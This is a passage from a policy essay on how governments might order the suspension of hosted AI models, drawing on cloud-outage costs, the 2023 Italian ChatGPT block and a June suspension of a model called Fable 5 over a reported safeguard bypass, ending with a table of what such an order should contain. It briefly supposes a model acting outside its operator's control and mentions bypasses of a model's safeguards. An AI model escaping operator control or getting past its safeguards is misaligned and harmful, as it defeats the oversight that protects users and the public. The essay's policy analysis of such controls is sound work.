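Officials will rarely know c in advance. Accidental failures are the best guide to the cost of closing data centres. On 20 October 2025 a fault disrupted Amazon's largest cloud region, a group of data centres in Virginia. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) reports that Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages, put the loss to US companies at $500 million to $650 million. The most severe phase lasted about 2 hours and 36 minutes, and patchier disruption continued for another seven and a half hours.

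CIR Magazine's *AWS outage* reports that CyberCube, a firm that analyses cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the outage had affected more than 2,000 large organisations and possibly 70,000 organisations in total. Its preliminary estimate of insured losses worldwide ranged from $38 million to $581 million (Insurance Journal, 2025). The top of that range is about 15 times the bottom, even though CyberCube made the estimate after the outage ended. An official estimating the cost beforehand would have even less information.

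Closing that region for a day over the hypothetical bank attacks would be very hard to justify. The closure would cost $500 million, and half the damage would continue elsewhere. Even if the attacks were certain, they would have to do more than $1 billion of damage a day for the closure to prevent more than it cost.

Parametrix (2026) and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, have modelled a longer failure. They estimate that a 24-hour outage of Amazon's Dublin region would cost British companies £1 billion in revenue, and the same outage in Virginia would cost them £650 million. These figures cover only companies that use the affected region directly, so they exclude losses further down the supply chain. The same analysis found that 91% of large health companies in the UK depended on cloud services, compared with 76% in finance.

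Smaller firms may bear most of the loss. Verisk's *Failure of a Top Cloud Service Provider Could Cost US Economy*, which describes an older model, estimates that losing a leading cloud provider for three to six days would cost the United States $15 billion, with businesses outside the 1,000 largest bearing 63% of it.

Hours of downtime are a poor measure of how much an outage matters. *The State as Tenant* (Commuri, 2026) links worsening cloud outages to market concentration. The three largest providers' share rose from about 58% in 2020 to 63% in 2025, while significant outages rose from about 80 hours a year to over 150. A five-point rise in market share seems too small to explain most of that increase. Parametrix's *Critical Cloud Outage Events Down in 2025, But Outage Risk Remains Significant* reports that total downtime fell in 2025, even though that year had the largest single event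 it had recorded. Before closing a data centre, an official should find out which services depend on it, because a short stop in Virginia could do more harm than a long one elsewhere.

### How well customers cope without a model

Losing a hosted model is usually less serious than losing a cloud region, because a company's other software keeps working. Customers are also used to interruptions. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Claude's API was available about 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April, which means roughly 20 hours of disruption. Google's Gemini took almost 15 hours to recover fully from an outage on 10 June, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026).

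Interruptions seem to be getting more common. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* reports that high-disruption days across four AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, with Claude accounting for 39 of the 51. The count may exaggerate the increase, because it relies on user complaints and a day counts as high-disruption when complaints about an app exceed ten times that app's median. Claude had attracted almost no complaints in early 2025, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, so some of its rise probably comes from having more users.

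A suspension lasting one afternoon would therefore feel to many customers like an ordinary service disruption. The June suspension of Fable 5 lasted more than 20 times as long as all of Claude's disruptions in those 90 days combined, although Anthropic's other models remained available.

That long suspension may still have done limited damage. Forrester's *Total Recall* argues that it was unlikely to affect companies substantially, because Fable 5 was so new that most hadn't built it into their products. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* describes greater harm, with the loss of a model disrupting whole business processes that companies have redesigned around it. Forrester is more convincing about June, since customers had had the model for only three days. NDTV's account better describes what might happen if a government withdrew a model that companies had relied on for a year.

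Customers who lose access to one model may not be able to switch to another, because backups can fail at the same time. Notebookcheck describes a day on which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems. One of Anthropic's two incidents that day lasted almost three hours and affected its Fable, Mythos and Opus models together, so a company that used Opus as its backup for Fable would have lost both. A rival provider may also lack the capacity to serve everyone who switches. CRN quotes the monitoring company ThousandEyes as saying that providers can't add AI capacity as quickly as ordinary web servers, because the hardware is specialised and scarce.

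Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block late that month, after OpenAI responded to the concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, measured the effects by comparing the public work of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in Austria, France and Spain. In the first two working days of the block, less experienced Italian programmers became about 10% more likely to produce some public work. Experienced programmers showed no general change, though over a slightly longer period they resolved fewer reported problems.

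Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, compared 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over the full four weeks and found that losing ChatGPT reduced code output in Italy by 6.4%. They argue that the earlier study covered too few days to detect such effects, since software projects go through repeated cycles of design, coding and testing. That's plausible, but the studies also used different measures of output and different comparison countries.

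The 6.4% figure probably understates the loss to regular users, because the average includes programmers who never used ChatGPT. Companies have also built far more around such models since 2023. Some Italians may have got round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs of increased use of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, but Bonabi and colleagues concluded that evasion probably had little effect on their results.

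A smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), asked ten heavy users in South Korea to do without these models for four working days. Some put off or gave up tasks, and one adjusted her schedule or worked overtime. Others said they understood their work better, or got more useful help from colleagues than a model would have given. But the participants were volunteers who knew the dates in advance, and one said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week. People who lost a model without warning would probably find it harder.

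### Which uses to exempt

The exemptions from the carbon market's suspension in 2011 covered steps that companies urgently needed to take and thieves couldn't profit from. Similarly, a use of AI should be exempt only if it is urgent, the user has no adequate backup, and continued access wouldn't add much to the threat.

Emergency services have the clearest case for an exemption. CRN reports that officials in Washington, D.C. warned that a US mobile network outage on 14 January 2026 might prevent some people from calling 911. The outage wasn't an AI failure, but suspending a hosted model could have the same effect if a dispatch centre came to depend on it. Hospitals would need exemptions for any clinical system without a safe manual alternative. A post quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* claimed that British hospitals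 were piloting Fable 5 when it became unavailable. A pilot shouldn't need an exemption, because a hospital that is only testing a model should still be able to work without it.

People who defend computer networks have a strong claim to keep access to AI models when the threat is a cyberattack. The list of defenders who regained Mythos 5 in late June covered more than 100 institutions, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. If officials had prepared that list in advance, those defenders could have kept access instead of losing it for two weeks.

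If the model itself is acting outside its operator's control, exempting a hospital from the suspension would leave a dangerous system running there. The provider should instead offer exempt users an older model or keep staff ready to take over by hand.

### What a usable order would contain

Each part of an order should prevent a particular failure. The time limit in this table is a suggestion.

| Part of the order | What it would require | Failure it prevents |
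| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence threshold | A written finding, supported by a repeatable test, that a stop would prevent more harm than it causes | A stop because of a rumour or a misread report |
| Scope | The exact models, versions and requests to block | A vague or unworkable limit that forces the provider to cut off everyone |
| Exempt uses | A list of users who keep access or get an older model | Loss of emergency services and cyber defence |
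| Expiry | An end after 72 hours unless officials renew the order on fresh evidence | A stop that outlasts the danger |
| Records | A ban on deleting relevant logs, requests and model versions | Loss of the evidence needed to find the cause |
| Notice | A public statement of what has stopped and when the order expires | Customers learning of the stop when their software fails |
| Reopening conditions | Published tests that the provider has to pass | Private bargaining over unrelated demands |
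| Independent review | A judge or expert panel that sees all the evidence within days | Officials punishing a company they dislike |
| Compensation | Payments to customers who had no part in the problem | Officials ignoring costs that other people bear |
| Rehearsals | Regular practice of both the stop and the restart | Delay because nobody knows whom to call or what else will fail |

In the first hours, an official could suspend access on the basis of one credible test if waiting might allow irreversible harm. The suspension should expire after 72 hours unless renewed, and renewal should require more evidence, such as a second team's results or signs of real attacks. If the provider hasn't fixed the problem, repeating the original test on the latest version would count as fresh evidence.

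The scope of a suspension has to match what the provider can enforce, and the June order's limit to foreign nationals did not. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the controls on foreigners inside the United States "just absurd", according to Steptoe. Officials should ask the provider which limits it can enforce before they write an order.

Records can disappear during a long suspension. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate bypasses. Unless it had paused deletion, it could have lost the requests from launch day, 9 June, by about 9 July. A suspension order should stop deletion for the accounts under investigation without giving officials access to other customers' data.

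Customers need a suspension notice precise enough to act on. In June, Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check aliases and fallback settings, because their software might call a suspended model under another name. The provider knows those names and could publish them with the notice.

A reopening condition has to be specific enough to test. When Lutnick lifted the June controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but nobody could test a model against that. A better condition, again with invented numbers, might be that outside testers succeed with the reported bypass in no more than ten of 1,000 attempts, and that the new safeguard blocks no more than 1% of harmless programming requests. A provider could run the same tests before asking to reopen.

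Anthropic had particular reason to want an independent review. Before the June order, it had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government took measures against the company, and Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* reports that a federal judge found they appeared designed to punish it rather than address a genuine security concern. That ruling doesn't show that the June order was also a punishment, but an outside reviewer could have examined the evidence and told the public whether it supported the order. The review could begin after the model was offline, so it wouldn't delay an urgent suspension.

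Customers can't rely on existing contracts and insurance to cover their losses. Coyer and Alafriz (2025), in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks*, report that both provide little relief in a widespread outage, and that small firms have the least power to negotiate better terms. According to UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, European and Asian businesses had no recourse in June.

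Parametrix's insurance policies pay out automatically once an outage has lasted longer than an agreed waiting period, and a government could compensate customers for a suspension in the same way. Customers might receive a fixed daily sum from the fourth day, without having to prove each loss. But officials who have to find the money may hesitate to stop a dangerous model. A cap on the total would reduce that reluctance, and the government could recover the money from the provider if the provider's negligence had caused the emergency.

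A-Team Insight recommends agreeing in advance who can trigger a stop, and testing the procedures for isolating a system. A night-time drill might have exposed the London Metal Exchange's communication failures before the nickel crisis of 2022. An AI drill should include a few large customers, who could switch to their backup models while the provider timed the change. If they all chose the same backup, its provider could check whether it had enough chips to serve them.
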